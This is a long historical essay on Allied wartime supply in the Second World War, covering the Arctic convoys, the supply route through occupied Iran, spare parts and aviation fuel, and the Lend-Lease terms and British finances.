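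The British used 77 warships to protect convoy PQ 18. These included an escort carrier (a small aircraft carrier), whose fighters could meet German bombers at sea, and enough destroyers to threaten the *Tirpitz* with a mass torpedo attack. Stalin assigned 48 long-range bombers, 10 torpedo bombers and 200 fighters to help. The Germans sank 13 of the 40 merchant ships and lost four U-boats and at least 22 aircraft. The *Tirpitz* did not attack. Churchill was relieved that so many ships had arrived, although the loss rate of almost a third was far above the average.

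On 9 October Churchill told Stalin that there would be no more escorted convoys until the landings in North Africa were over. In the meantime, ships would sail alone from Iceland, about 200 miles apart, during the moonless nights around the start of November. Stalin replied only, "Your message of October 9 received. Thank you."

At General Marshall's request, Churchill had already let the Americans unload 154 fighters from the ships of the next convoy, PQ 19, because they needed the aircraft for North Africa. Marshall promised to send replacements through Alaska.

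Convoys resumed in December. On the last day of the year two large German warships attacked a convoy, but British destroyers and cruisers drove them off, and the convoy lost no merchant ships. The attack still made the next sailings harder to arrange. In January 1943 Churchill told Stalin that the Admiralty would have to provide more escorts than it had planned, because the Germans clearly meant to use surface ships again.

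At the end of March 1943 Churchill postponed the next convoy because the *Tirpitz* and other heavy ships had gathered at Narvik. He added that after early May Britain would need its escorts in the Mediterranean. Stalin called the loss of supplies catastrophic.

Churchill and Stalin quarrelled again that autumn, when Churchill offered to resume the convoys but would not treat them as a contractual obligation. Stalin insisted that Britain was obliged to deliver the supplies. Churchill found the reply so offensive that he handed it back to the Soviet ambassador. The convoys still resumed in November.

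### How one battleship delayed supplies

The *Tirpitz* put to sea against the convoys twice, in March and July 1942, and sank no merchant ships. In March she passed within about 80 miles of PQ 12 without finding it. Twelve British torpedo aircraft then attacked her and missed. The German naval staff became more reluctant to risk her, but from then on every convoy to north Russia required a major operation by the Home Fleet, which tied up ships that the Royal Navy urgently wanted in the Indian Ocean. British bombers attacked her at her anchorage four times between January and April 1942, losing twelve aircraft without scoring a hit.

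Decisions not to sail caused much more of the delay than sinkings did. The four gaps in sailings totalled 585 days, 43 per cent of the time between the departures of the first and last outward convoys. Over the whole war, the Germans sank only about 7 per cent of the cargo sent to north Russia. Even the 430 tanks lost with PQ 17 were fewer than the 500 that Britain and the United States had promised each month under the First Protocol. Unlike sunk cargo, however, the cargo of a cancelled convoy could still go later or by another route.

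The *Tirpitz* accounts for only some of the 585 days. She was a main reason for the first gap and part of the reason for the third, but landings elsewhere were the main reason for the second and fourth. Her indirect effect was larger, because each convoy needed so many warships to protect it from her that it competed with those landings for ships.

British leaders could defend the suspensions by pointing to a shortage of escorts. The North African landings required 240 British warships, and PQ 18 had used almost a third as many to get 27 merchant ships through. Churchill told Stalin in August 1942 that the landings would help the Soviet Union more than any other operation possible that year. The landings also helped the Allies reopen the Mediterranean in 1943, which greatly shortened the voyage to Iran. Waiting for better conditions probably saved many ships, since losses were much lower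 after 1942.

But the Soviet government had no say in where British escorts went, and the delays came at a bad time for its army. On 3 October 1942, Stalin wrote that German aircraft controlled the air over Stalingrad and that he did not have enough fighters to protect his troops. Six days later, in the message that announced the second suspension, Churchill promised him 150 Spitfires by way of the Persian Gulf.

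## The supply route through Iran

The 150 Spitfires that Churchill promised Stalin in October 1942 were to travel through Iran, which Britain and the Soviet Union had invaded the year before. The route ran north from ports at the head of the Persian Gulf, across the mountains, to the Soviet-occupied part of Iran. German bombers in Norway could not reach it, and ice never closed it. But in October 1941 the Iranian railway could carry hardly one shipload of supplies for the Soviet Union a month, about 6,000 tons.

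### The invasion of August 1941

Iran was neutral when Germany attacked the Soviet Union. Britain and the Soviet Union demanded that its ruler, Reza Shah, expel the Germans living there, and cited his refusal to expel all of them as their reason for invading. They also wanted the new railway from the Gulf to the Caspian Sea, and Britain wanted to protect the oilfields and the large refinery at Abadan.

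On 25 August 1941 Soviet armies entered Iran from the north, while British and Indian troops attacked from Iraq and the Gulf. Iran's nine divisions could not stop them, and the fighting ended within a week. About 850 Iranians died, along with 40 Soviet soldiers and 22 from the British side. Reza Shah abdicated on 16 September in favour of his 21-year-old son, Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, and went into exile in South Africa.

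The Soviet Union held the north of Iran and Britain the south. In a treaty of January 1942, Iran agreed to let them use its railway, roads and ports. In return, they recognised its independence and promised to withdraw within six months of the end of the war. The United States was not a party to these arrangements, so at first its officials could work in Iran only as assistants to the British.

### A port, a railway and a truck factory

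The most important ports for Soviet supplies were Khorramshahr and Bandar Shahpur, and in 1941 each had a single berth for large ships. Abadan was busy loading oil, and Basra, across the border in Iraq, was full of cargo for the British army.

The railway climbed from Bandar Shahpur to Tehran through some of the most difficult mountain country in the world. It had light rails, no automatic signals and too few powerful locomotives. According to *The Persian Gulf*, an account of the merchant ships that sailed there, Reza Shah had given it a different gauge from the neighbouring Soviet and Iraqi lines because he distrusted both countries. One Liberty ship carried 10 to 15 trainloads of cargo, according to HistoryNet. Extra berths were therefore of little use without more trains, and the locomotives and wagons for those trains had to come through the same ports.

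The United Kingdom Commercial Corporation, a trading company backed by the British government, ran trucks over four other routes, mostly on very poor dirt roads. One began by rail from Karachi, then in India, and Soviet officials complained that it delivered supplies too far from the front.

American factories shipped trucks and bombers to Iran in pieces. Workers assembled the bombers at Abadan and the trucks at two plants, one at Andimeshk on the railway and the other at a port. Coakley names the port as Khorramshahr on one page and Bandar Shahpur on the next. Crating the trucks saved shipping space, and once assembled they could carry other supplies north before Soviet forces took them over.

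The US Army's *Contracting in the Persian Corridor* describes how General Motors built and ran truck assembly plants under contract to the Army. The Army also hired Kuwaiti boatbuilders, who made several hundred 60-ton barges for the rivers of Iraq. The truck plants' output stayed low in 1942 because the ports and roads could not handle enough crates. By the start of 1945, one plant was assembling 5,000 trucks a month, according to a British report in the Qatar Digital Library.

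### Why so little arrived in 1942

In the autumn of 1941 the British planned to be carrying 72,000 long tons of aid a month through Iran to the Soviet Union by the following spring, but they fell far short. Britain needed its engineers and railwaymen to supply its own armies in Egypt and Iraq. The Soviet government preferred the Arctic route, apparently in part because it did not want a strong British or American presence in Iran, near its border.

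The United States gave the work a low priority. General Raymond Wheeler, who led the American mission to Iran, asked for more than 25,000 men. The War Department allotted him 6,950 and expected to move only 654 of them by September 1942. At the beginning of July, about 1,000 Americans were in the country, most of them civilians.

Washington sent more ships to the Gulf that spring after German attacks reduced the Arctic convoys. Colonel Don Shingler, Wheeler's successor, warned in May that the ports would not be able to unload 120,000 tons of Soviet cargo a month before the end of October. Even then, he expected trains and trucks to carry away only 78,000 tons a month. American ports sent 87,000 tons in May, 91,000 in June and more than 60,000 in both July and August. In August the railway carried 35,770 tons in all, of which 12,440 were for the Soviet Union.

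Ships waited at anchor for weeks. In a despatch published in The London Gazette (1946), the British commander in Persia and Iraq blamed optimistic estimates of port capacity, cranes that arrived late and awkward cargo. The queue also grew because the Allies had sent extra cargo to allow for sinkings, and fewer ships were sunk than they had expected.

Vego gives the voyage to Iran round Africa as 14,500 miles and 76 days. The route from New York to Murmansk by way of Iceland was roughly 4,000 to 4,500 nautical miles. Some ships bound for Iran went through the Panama Canal and south of Australia instead. The Liberty ship *Jonathan Grout* took that route and arrived in March 1943, 80 days after leaving New York. Its crew found other ships already waiting, one of them since 19 January.

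Between October 1942 and February 1943, ships spent an average of 55 days in the Gulf. With 76 days at sea each way, a round voyage took 207 days. If unloading had taken ten days, the voyage would have taken 162 days, and the same ships could have delivered over a quarter more cargo in a year.

The route was not entirely safe either, despite the distance. *The Persian Gulf* reports that 205 Allied merchant ships were sunk in the Indian Ocean in 1942 and 82 in 1943, though many of these were on other routes. In June 1943 a Japanese submarine sank the *Henry Knox*, which was carrying tanks, fighters and gunpowder to the Soviet Union.

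Unloading improved before inland transport did. In the last four months of 1942, the British landed 152,000 tons of aid for the Soviet Union and sent 149,000 tons north. In February 1943, 83,000 tons were landed at the ports, but trains and trucks took away only 51,000. Cargo was accumulating on shore as the queue of ships got shorter.

### The American takeover

On 16 July 1942, as Britain suspended the Arctic convoys, Roosevelt proposed that the US Army take over the railway in the British zone. Churchill discussed the idea with American and British officers in Tehran and Cairo and formally accepted on 22 August. He wanted the Americans to run the main ports too, and admitted that Britain could not find the resources without them. The Combined Chiefs of Staff approved the plan on 22 September, and Roosevelt ordered the War Department to carry it out on 2 October.

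Officers in the Middle East had thought that about 8,400 American soldiers would be enough. Planners in Washington calculated that a self-contained force would need almost 24,000, along with 75 more locomotives, 2,200 freight wagons and 7,200 trucks. To find the men and equipment quickly, they proposed to divert nearly 9,000 soldiers from the build-up in Britain for the invasion of western Europe, and to take back 500 heavy trucks already assigned to the British.

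The voyage to the Gulf was so long that every ship sent there meant about two and a half fewer sailings to Britain. Moving the new force would take an estimated 44 sailings, which would mean 110 fewer to Britain. Coakley still considers this only a minor reason the invasion of western Europe had to wait until 1944.

British planners noticed that ships bringing American equipment to expand the route would need the same berths as ships carrying aid for the Soviet Union, so the expansion would at first reduce deliveries. The Allies cut the planned equipment shipments from ten a month to five.

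Britain and the United States had to agree on who would control the traffic. Britain was responsible for defending Iran and might have to move an army north if the Germans broke through the Caucasus. The British commander therefore kept the right to decide what the railway carried, although the American commander could appeal to the Combined Chiefs. The minimum needs of British forces and Iranian civilians were to come first, and Soviet aid would take the remaining space.

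The first American troops landed in December 1942. They gradually took over the ports and railway from January, and had almost finished by 1 May 1943. The force grew to about 30,000. Its men worked in summer temperatures above 110 degrees Fahrenheit and in sandstorms that lasted for days, according to Defense Media Network.

### Deliveries from 1942 to 1944

Coakley takes most of his tonnage figures from Motter's *The Persian Corridor and Aid to Russia* (1952), the US Army's official history of the route. They show how quickly deliveries grew once the men and equipment had arrived:

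| Month | Soviet aid delivered (long tons) | Who ran the ports and railway |
|---|---|---|
| September 1942 | 40,000 | Britain |
| January 1943 | 51,000 | Britain, with the handover starting |
| April 1943 | 101,000 | Handover nearly complete |
| September 1943 | 199,000 | United States |
| July 1944 | 282,000 | United States |

The London Gazette gives slightly lower figures for the early months, 35,000 tons in September and 45,000 in January. The British commander may have left out trucks that arrived in crates, which came to 5,000 tons in September and 8,000 in January.

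The Allies had set a target of 200,000 tons a month. They reached it a year after the Combined Chiefs approved the American plan, 14 months after Roosevelt's proposal and two years after the invasion. Tonnage peaked ten months later. Averell Harriman, who represented Roosevelt in London, had expected the route to reach full capacity by February 1943, while the British had thought June more realistic.

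The railway accounted for most of the improvement. Its total traffic grew from 36,000 tons in August 1942 to 175,000 in October 1943, close to the planners' target of 180,000. The planners had also hoped to move 172,000 tons a month by truck, but the United States never sent a large enough fleet. Bandar Shahpur had previously had one large berth, but Qatar Digital Library's *Persia Intelligence Report* (1946) lists room for five ships there.

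British work contributed to these results. The British commander pointed out that the Americans arrived when much of the heavy preparation was finished and about to take effect. Deliveries doubled between January and April 1943, before the handover was complete, which supports his claim. But later growth needed men and locomotives that Britain did not have.

The new capacity came too late for the battle of Stalingrad, which ended in February 1943, and for the Second Protocol, which expired in June. Coakley criticises the Allies for giving Soviet supplies and their shipping almost the highest priority, but the only secure route one of the lowest. From October 1943 the route could carry more than the Allies needed to send. The Foreign Economic Administration's *Status of the Soviet Aid Program as of May 31, 1944* (1944) reports that ships left North America for the Gulf with 314,100 tons in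 May 1944, more than half of that month's shipments to the Soviet Union.

### What the route cost Iran

Britain and the United States could rebuild the ports and decide which trains ran first because foreign troops controlled Iran. ibiblio's *The Middle East Theater*, a guide to the US Army's histories, calls Iran "the silent and little-consulted partner". A neutral Iranian government could have limited the traffic or closed the route, as Japan could have stopped Soviet ships in the Pacific.

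The occupation made food scarce and expensive. Allied armies paid for local supplies and labor in Iranian currency, and the government had to print more of it. Few civilian goods were coming in, and prices rose several times over. Military traffic also used trains and trucks that could have taken grain to the towns. Soviet forces held much of the best farmland, and Iranians in the south accused them of keeping its grain from the rest of the country. Tens of thousands of Polish soldiers and refugees also arrived from the Soviet Union and needed food.

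In December 1942 crowds rioted over bread in Tehran. Estimates of deaths in the famine of 1942–43 range from a modest number to more than 4 million. The highest are hard to believe, because they would mean over a quarter of the population died. The agreement on rail traffic reserved space for essential civilian needs, but the occupying powers decided what counted as essential.

### The Soviet withdrawal in 1946

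Once ships could use the Black Sea, the Allies no longer needed the route. Bandar Shahpur stopped handling Soviet aid on 1 January 1945, according to the British report in the Qatar Digital Library.

Under the 1942 treaty, all foreign forces had to leave Iran by 2 March 1946, six months after Japan's surrender. American and British troops met the deadline, but the Soviet Union kept soldiers in the north. In November 1945 its supporters had set up a separate government in Iranian Azerbaijan, with its capital at Tabriz, and Soviet troops had prevented the Iranian army from intervening. A Kurdish republic followed at Mahabad, also with Soviet backing.

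Iran complained to the new United Nations Security Council, with American support. Prime Minister Ahmad Qavam also negotiated directly with Stalin and offered the Soviet Union a share in an oil company in northern Iran, subject to parliament's approval. The last Soviet troops left in May 1946. Historians disagree about whether American pressure or the oil agreement contributed more to the withdrawal. Iranian forces retook Azerbaijan and Mahabad in December 1946, and the Iranian parliament rejected the oil agreement in 1947.

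## Spare parts, fuel and factory equipment from abroad

The trucks assembled in Iran carried supplies north and then joined the Soviet army. After that, they needed American tyres and gearbox parts, and mechanics who knew the vehicle or could read its manual. Tanks also needed ammunition for their guns, and aircraft needed a particular grade of fuel. For as long as the recipients kept a machine in service, they had to import whatever they could not make for it.

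### American tanks in North Africa

Between July and October 1941, four convoys brought 311 American tanks to Egypt, nearly all of them M3 Stuart light tanks. By the end of October, the British army had issued 188 to its 4th Armoured Brigade, according to *Equipping a New Army* (Rommel's Riposte, 2019). Another 90, or 29 per cent of those delivered, were still in ordnance workshops for modification.

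The next American tank, the M3 medium, came in two versions that the British called the Lee and the Grant. Tank Archives' *American Generals in King George's Court* (2023) describes a British trial of a Lee in the autumn of 1941. The engine misfired, a suspension spring broke, and the tank leaked oil and hydraulic fluid, which the British could not easily replace. It then stood idle while they waited for parts.

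This was only one tank, and Hall and Wrigley judge the mechanical reliability of the basic American design to have been first-class. Lippman, writing for Warfare History Network, adds that the Grants reached Egypt well packed, with spare parts that fitted without filing or bending. The Eighth Army had 167 Grants when it first used them in battle, in May 1942. Even reliable tanks, however, needed hydraulic fluid to keep running.

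The United States sent people as well as parts. In May 1941, seven months before it entered the war, it attached a group of military and civilian observers to its embassy staff in Cairo. According to a US Army history reproduced by EUCMH, this group was the beginning of a force to maintain Lend-Lease equipment, teach the British to use it and report on how it performed in battle. The American army therefore learned how its tanks performed in combat before its own crews fought in them.

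The Grant carried a 75 mm gun in its hull and a 37 mm gun in its turret. Tactical and Technical Trends' *Tank Requirements in Libyan Fighting* (1942), an American intelligence report, found that crews wanted room for 80 to 90 rounds of 75 mm ammunition. They were willing to give up their 37 mm and machine-gun ammunition and remove the front hull machine guns to make space.

American machine guns and the Thompson sub-machine gun also added to the ammunition that the British army had to obtain, because they needed .30, .45 and .50-inch cartridges. The army's standard rifle fired .303-inch rounds, and early in 1941 planners wanted 450 million of these a month. Hall and Wrigley put peak monthly output at 170 million in Britain and 90 million in Canada, some of it for Canada's own forces. Britain received at most 50 million a month from the United States. Even if all three peaks had come in the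 same month, Britain would have been 140 million rounds short.

Britain also relied on the United States for heavy transporters to move its tanks. These reduced wear on a tank's engine and tracks on long road journeys and could bring broken-down tanks back to a workshop. British makers of heavy lorries had largely switched to building tanks, so the army got 4,793 transporters from American factories.

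### British and American tanks in Soviet service

The official American tables in ibiblio's *Appendix "B"* count aircraft, engines and propellers, but give no quantities for other aircraft spares. They cannot show what share of all Lend-Lease went on spares. British figures for the Soviet Union are more detailed. Clement Attlee, the Prime Minister, gave Parliament a list of everything sent between October 1941 and March 1946, printed in Hansard's *Russia (British Empire War Assistance)*. It allows a rough comparison of machines and spares:

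| Equipment sent | Spares sent | Spares per machine |
|---|---|---|
| 7,778 tanks and Bren carriers | 20,145 tons | 2.6 tons |
| 6,064 lorries, ambulances and motorcycles | 4,090 tons | 0.7 tons |
| 7,411 aircraft | 976 engines | One engine for every 7.6 aircraft |

The Valentine, the most numerous British tank in Soviet service, weighed about 16 tons, so the spares for each vehicle came to roughly a sixth of that. The true proportion may be higher, because the first row includes Canadian vehicles and Canada may have sent spares of its own.

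Attlee's list also gives a value for some of the spares. Of the 7,411 aircraft, 3,129 came directly from the United States on Britain's account, along with £8.8 million of spares for aircraft, engines and vehicles. The spares come to about £2,800 per aircraft, less than the price of one Packard Merlin engine.

Because British guns needed British ammunition, Britain sent 2.8 million rounds for the two-pounder gun, the main weapon of most of the early tanks, and 53 million for the Besa machine guns mounted beside it. It also sent 20.8 million rounds of .45-inch ammunition but only 103 Thompson guns, so most of these rounds must have been for guns that had arrived another way, probably as part of the tanks' equipment.

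Machines did not always arrive with their spare parts. Tank Archives' *Careless Lend Lease* (2022) translates a Soviet memorandum of March 1945 about American M4A2 Shermans. Officers complained that they did not know in advance whether a tank would come with its tools and spare parts, or even in working order. This delayed the issue of tanks and the training of crews. The 61st convoy brought 87 tanks without optical sights, and the 63rd, which sailed about ten weeks later, brought only 72 spare sights.

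Mechanics often deal with shortages by cannibalising, or taking parts from one machine to repair others. If three tanks each lack a different part, mechanics can strip one to repair the other two. This could not help the 87 Shermans, because they all lacked the same part.

The Soviet army took mainly the diesel version of the Sherman. Its own T-34 tanks also ran on diesel, so it could supply both with the same kind of fuel.

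### Trucks abandoned for want of spares

In January 1942 part of the British 1st Armoured Division had to abandon many of its trucks near Benghazi, in Libya, because it had too few spare parts. The blog Weapons and Warfare blames the Ministry of Supply, which had tried to produce as many vehicles as possible and neglected the parts needed to keep them running. The trucks were not American, but a government that relied on foreign factories could make the same mistake, and its replacement parts would have to cross an ocean.

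Suppose a factory can make either 100 trucks, or 90 trucks and enough parts to keep them all running for a year. If a third of the trucks break down without parts, making 100 trucks leaves 67 in service at the end of the year, while making 90 with parts leaves all 90 in service, although the production figures would show ten fewer trucks built.

The American army reduced the problem by using fewer types of vehicle. Its two-and-a-half-ton truck both carried loads and towed guns, while the British used different vehicles for the two jobs and had to stock parts for each.

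An army also had to order parts long before it needed them. The British command in the Middle East sent its forecasts for April to December 1942 to a supply office in New Delhi, according to a despatch in The London Gazette. But it could count on its allotment of weapons from the United States for only a month at a time that year.

### High-octane fuel in the Battle of Britain

A supercharger can raise an engine's power only up to a limit, because too much pressure makes the fuel explode too early, which damages the engine. A fuel's octane number measures how well it resists this. In 1940 the Royal Air Force changed its main fighters from 87-octane to 100-octane fuel, which let pilots roughly double the extra pressure from the Merlin engine's supercharger, from about 6 to 12 pounds per square inch.

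The RAF switched its Hurricanes, Spitfires and Defiants to 100-octane fuel before its Blenheim fighters and Gladiators, according to documents discussed in the forum thread *Use of 100 Octane Fuel in the RAF during BOB*. When an airfield emptied a tank of the old fuel, the RAF refilled it with the new. The front-line Hurricane and Spitfire squadrons had converted by about June 1940, shortly before the Battle of Britain.

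Popular accounts often credit the United States with this fuel. Military History Now's *High Octane Victory* (2024) traces it to Eugène Houdry, a French engineer who worked with the American company Sun Oil to develop a new way of breaking down crude oil, and claims that British refineries could not make it. The Royal Society of Chemistry's *The secret fuel that made the Spitfire supreme* (2022) also says the United States developed and supplied it.

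American refineries sold Britain 100-octane fuel made to a British specification, which differed from the American air force's. Britain also obtained the fuel from refineries in the Dutch West Indies and Iran, and made some at Billingham in north-east England. British stocks are usually put at about 340,000 tons in July 1940 and more than 400,000 in October. If these figures are right, the RAF was in no danger of running out during the Battle of Britain, although most of this fuel had come from overseas.

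Estimates of the fuel's effect on performance also vary. The Royal Society of Chemistry puts the Spitfire's gain at 25 miles an hour at sea level and 34 at 10,000 feet. The Runway, an Australian air force website, gives 25 to 30 miles an hour at low and medium altitudes, and concludes that this made the Spitfire at least equal to the German Me 109 at all altitudes. That conclusion does not follow, because the better fuel made little difference above about 17,000 feet, where the supercharger could not supply the extra pressure in the thin air.

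The historian Gavin Bailey judged the difference between the fuels "marginal and perhaps even insignificant", as quoted in another forum thread, *100-octane fuel in the RAF in 1940*. He also argued that writers had underrated the fighters' improved propellers. A contributor to the thread rightly replies that better propellers do not make the fuel unimportant. The contributor also argues that Britain and the United States would hardly have spent so much on a fuel that achieved so little. This argument is weaker, because governments can overestimate what they are buying, but the test figures do support a real gain at lower altitudes.

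It is much harder to establish whether that gain decided the battle. Legion Magazine claims that without the fuel Britain might well have lost the battle and the war. It quotes Air Chief Marshal Arthur Tedder, who named suitable fuel as one of three causes of victory, alongside the pilots and the Merlin engine. Tedder's remark shows that a senior officer valued the fuel, but it does not show that the RAF would have lost without it.

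### Aviation fuel for the Soviet Union

The Soviet Union depended on imported aviation fuel for longer. According to the National WWII Museum, Lend-Lease deliveries of this fuel equalled more than half of Soviet wartime production, so at least a third of the total supply was imported. Very little of this can have come from Britain, whose Air Ministry sent 14,146 tons of petrol, oil and similar products. The United States sent 2.7 million tons of petroleum products of all kinds.

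A third probably understates Soviet dependence on imported aviation fuel. Soviet refineries mostly made aviation petrol of less than 80 octane, and they mixed it with imported high-octane fuel to improve it. Losing the imports would therefore also have lowered the quality of the remaining fuel.

### Metals, machine tools and whole factories

Imported materials let the Soviet Union make weapons to its own designs, with parts and ammunition it already produced. American aluminium made up 42 per cent of the Soviet supply, according to the museum. Attlee listed another 30,000 tons from Canada and 2,000 from Britain. Existing factories could use the metal at once in aircraft and T-34 tank engines.

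Britain also sent the Soviet Union, or bought for it, 40,000 tons of copper, 28,050 tons of tin and 114,359 tons of rubber. It supplied industrial diamonds worth £1.4 million as well. These were a small item by value, but factories used them to shape the hard cutting tools that worked other metals.

Machine tools such as lathes, drills and milling machines took somewhat longer to help, because factories had to install them and train people to operate them. The usual figure for American deliveries is about 38,000 machine tools. Britain sent £13.1 million of machine tools, £12.3 million of power plant and £9.1 million of electrical equipment. The factories that the Soviet government had moved east of the Urals needed electricity as well as machines.

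Complete factories took much longer to become useful. The United States shipped a Ford tyre factory to the Soviet Union, but it seems to have made few if any tyres before the war ended. Meanwhile, the Soviet army needed finished tyres. Britain alone sent 72,000, about 17 for every lorry and ambulance it supplied, so many were probably for vehicles from elsewhere. American equipment also went into a new oil refinery at Guryev, near the Caspian Sea. Construction began in 1943, and the refinery opened in September 1945, four months after Germany surrendered.

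The British totals also include equipment that arrived too late for the war. Weapons shipments almost stopped when Germany surrendered, but until at least March 1946 Britain kept shipping machinery it had already agreed to supply. The Soviet government was paying for these civil supplies, 40 per cent in gold or dollars and the rest on credit.

A shortage of shipping space limited both kinds of aid, since lathes and trucks competed for the same room. General Giffard Martel, who had led the British military mission in Moscow, said in 1944 that Britain could not find enough shipping to send lorries and power tools on the scale its own armies considered normal, according to a newspaper report in Papers Past.

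In the autumn of 1941, finished weapons were a better use of shipping space than factory equipment. The first American P-40 fighters took two to three months to reach north Russia, while the Guryev refinery took about two years to build. But the fighters needed imported parts and high-octane fuel as long as they flew, and the refinery could make fuel from Soviet oil for decades. Some plants still depended on imports after they were built. A tyre factory, for instance, needed rubber, and natural rubber had to come from the tropics.

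## American terms, the cut-off of August 1945 and the British loan

Roosevelt did not want money for Lend-Lease. Allied debts from the First World War had strained relations for years, and most of the debtors had stopped paying in the 1930s. But the Lend-Lease Act required him to obtain some benefit in return, and by the summer of 1941 his officials were deciding what to ask of Britain.

They first considered repayment in goods, such as rubber and tin for American stockpiles and ships built over several years, according to *Financial Policy 1939-45* (Sayers, 1956), a British official history that draws on Treasury files. They soon dropped the idea, partly because large deliveries would have damaged British trade after the war. Roosevelt preferred an agreement on postwar aims and gave the negotiation to the State Department, whose head, Cordell Hull, had long campaigned for freer trade.

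### Article VII

On 28 July 1941 Dean Acheson of the State Department handed a draft of the Lend-Lease agreement to the economist John Maynard Keynes, who was negotiating in Washington for the British Treasury. Keynes was relieved that its seventh article imposed no war debt in cash or goods. But it also required both countries to prevent discrimination against each other's products.

This threatened imperial preference, the system of lower tariffs within the Empire that Britain and the Dominions had agreed at Ottawa in 1932. If Britain charged a 10 per cent duty on American apples and none on Canadian ones, the Canadian grower had a preference of 10 percentage points. Keynes asked Acheson whether the clause would rule out such preferences, and Acheson thought it would. Several British ministers were devoted to the system, and they could not change it without the Dominions.

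Treasury officials were also worried because they expected Britain to be so short of dollars after the war that it would have to restrict imports from America while buying freely from countries that accepted sterling. When Keynes asked whether the clause would also forbid such controls, Acheson replied that some people might read it that way.

Roosevelt and Churchill disagreed over trade in August 1941, when they drafted the Atlantic Charter, their statement of war aims. Roosevelt wanted it to promise access to goods "without discrimination and on equal terms". Churchill objected that he would have to consult the Dominions, and Roosevelt agreed to drop "without discrimination". The State Department then pursued the same aim through the Lend-Lease agreement.

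After Pearl Harbor, some officials in London argued that allies fighting the same war should owe each other nothing further. But Britain had already accepted aid under the Lend-Lease Act, and replacing it would have reopened the debate in Congress.

In February 1942 the War Cabinet wanted to attach notes explaining how Britain understood Article VII, but British negotiators could not find wording that protected Britain without convincing the Americans that it would never give up imperial preference. Roosevelt then telegraphed Churchill to ask him to sign without notes, and the American embassy passed on the message in a letter of 12 February. According to the summary in the Churchill Archives Centre's catalogue (1942), Roosevelt was not asking Britain to trade away the principle of imperial preference, but he wanted nothing excluded from later talks. Sayers writes that Roosevelt also told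 Churchill that, in his personal view, Article VII contained no commitment to abolish the system. The War Cabinet accepted this assurance, although it could not publish it, and Britain signed on 23 February.

In its final text, Article VII of the UK Government's *Agreement between the Governments of the United Kingdom and the United States* (1942) required that the eventual settlement not "burden commerce between the two countries". The settlement was to include agreed action, open to other countries, to expand production, employment and trade. The two governments would also work towards "the elimination of all forms of discriminatory treatment in international commerce" and lower tariffs. They were to begin talks soon and take economic conditions into account. Britain had therefore bound itself to negotiate, but it could ask for lower American tariffs in return for any preference it gave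 up.

Article V let the President reclaim any surviving goods he thought useful to the United States. Article VI promised Britain credit in the final settlement for the aid it had given the Americans.

Clement Attlee, the deputy prime minister, announced the terms in the Commons the next day (Hansard, 1942). When a member asked what eliminating discrimination meant, he replied that neither country had made any commitment on tariffs or preferences before the talks. But *War Cabinet Submission*, a paper by the Australian ministers Evatt and Chifley, reports that American officials admitted they had the removal of imperial preference in mind, though they called it an objective, not a specific undertaking. The Australian government was willing to modify preference if trade and employment grew, and suggested inserting "progressive" before "elimination", but the final text does not contain the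 word.

Other recipients accepted the same clause. The US Government's *Report to the 78th Congress on Lend-Lease Operations* lists identical agreements with the Soviet Union and seven European governments in exile. Canada took no Lend-Lease but also accepted the principles of Article VII in November 1942.

The talks moved slowly. Three years after Britain signed, Churchill wrote in a 1945 letter, *The British Prime Minister (Churchill) to President Roosevelt*, that a recent series of meetings between British and American officials had been informal and bound neither government.

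### The export White Paper

Britain gave a second undertaking in September 1941, and this one took effect at once. American manufacturers had complained even before the first Lend-Lease cargoes reached British ports. They said they were losing South American customers to British machinery, that Britain was still sending tinplate to Argentina, and that American drugstores still stocked Sheffield razor blades. The manufacturers could not get enough steel, partly because their government was sending so much to Britain.

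Britain had already cut its exports sharply, but it needed some of them to pay for food from countries such as Argentina. American officials still wanted a public promise about exports before they asked Congress for more money. In one draft, they told Britain to concentrate on "traditional articles" such as Scotch whisky and fine textiles, which an earlier version had specified as Harris tweeds. The Treasury adviser Dennis Robertson protested that this made Britain sound like a picturesque little country that had never built a railway.

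Britain published its export policy in a White Paper, or official policy statement, dated 10 September 1941. The policy was formally a British decision, but the two governments had negotiated it line by line. Britain would not export goods made from Lend-Lease materials, or use similar materials to enter new markets or expand its sales at the expense of American exporters. It also accepted limits on materials that were scarce in the United States, even if it had paid cash for them.

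Britain secured one important concession, the principle of substitution. Suppose a fifth of Britain's steel came from America and four-fifths of all its steel went into war production. Nobody could trace a particular bar, so the Americans agreed to treat all the American steel as having gone into the war. British firms could then export some goods made from the remaining fifth.

Smaller products also caused much trouble. The Bank of England's *Lend-Lease Administration*, an internal history, describes electric lamps that Britain exported to the Empire and South America. American components made up about a tenth of their value. If the American government refused to supply them under Lend-Lease, Britain could stop exporting the lamps or ask the United States to supply whole lamps instead. Supplying whole lamps would have required either ten times as much Lend-Lease aid or payment in dollars.

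The British tried to replace the White Paper in 1942, 1943 and 1944, and failed each time. In late 1944 they decided to pay dollars for raw materials and most manufactured goods from the following January, which removed most of the grounds for dispute. By then British planners thought exports would have to grow fivefold to reach one and a half times their prewar volume, which implies that exports had fallen to about 30 per cent of the prewar level.

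It is uncertain how much the White Paper contributed to this fall. Sayers doubts that it did large-scale immediate harm, because factories had turned to war work and shipping was scarce. He is more certain that it broke long-standing trade connections, especially in South America.

### Sterling balances and the limit on reserves

Britain also owed large sums to countries that had supplied it on credit. When the British army bought food or hired labour in India or Egypt, Britain credited the cost in pounds to an account in London. These sterling balances were debts that Britain would have to honour with exports, or with gold and dollars, after the war. They grew from about £550 million at the end of 1939 to more than £3.3 billion by the middle of 1945:

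| Creditors | End of 1944 (£ million) | Mid-1945 (£ million) |
|---|---|---|
| India, Burma and the Middle East | 1,537 | 1,732 |
| Australia, New Zealand, South Africa and Ireland | 342 | 384 |
| Colonies and other sterling-area countries | 555 | 607 |
| North and South America | 280 | 303 |
| Europe and its overseas territories | 299 | 267 |
| Rest of the world | 60 | 62 |
| **Total** | **3,073** | **3,355** |

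The first three rows cover the sterling area, a group of mainly Commonwealth countries that kept their reserves in London. India alone held about 40 per cent of the area's balances. Keynes joked that someone who owed a bank £1,000 was at its mercy, but that the bank was at the mercy of someone who owed it £1 million. Sayers objects that Britain had many creditors, with different needs and political attitudes.

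Britain had almost run out of gold and dollars by early 1941. As its reserves recovered, American officials asked why their taxpayers should keep giving Britain goods it could afford to buy. The British answered that their reserves had to grow with their debts, because suppliers would stop accepting sterling if they lost confidence in it.

Early in 1943 Roosevelt ruled that British reserves should stay between $600 million and $1 billion. His officials enforced the ruling by shrinking Lend-Lease but did not tell the British, who had no firm news of it until August. They removed $48 million of civilian tobacco from the programme and asked Britain to supply, free of charge, raw materials that had earned it about $130 million a year. Further exclusions in the winter of 1943–44 cost the sterling area $200 million.

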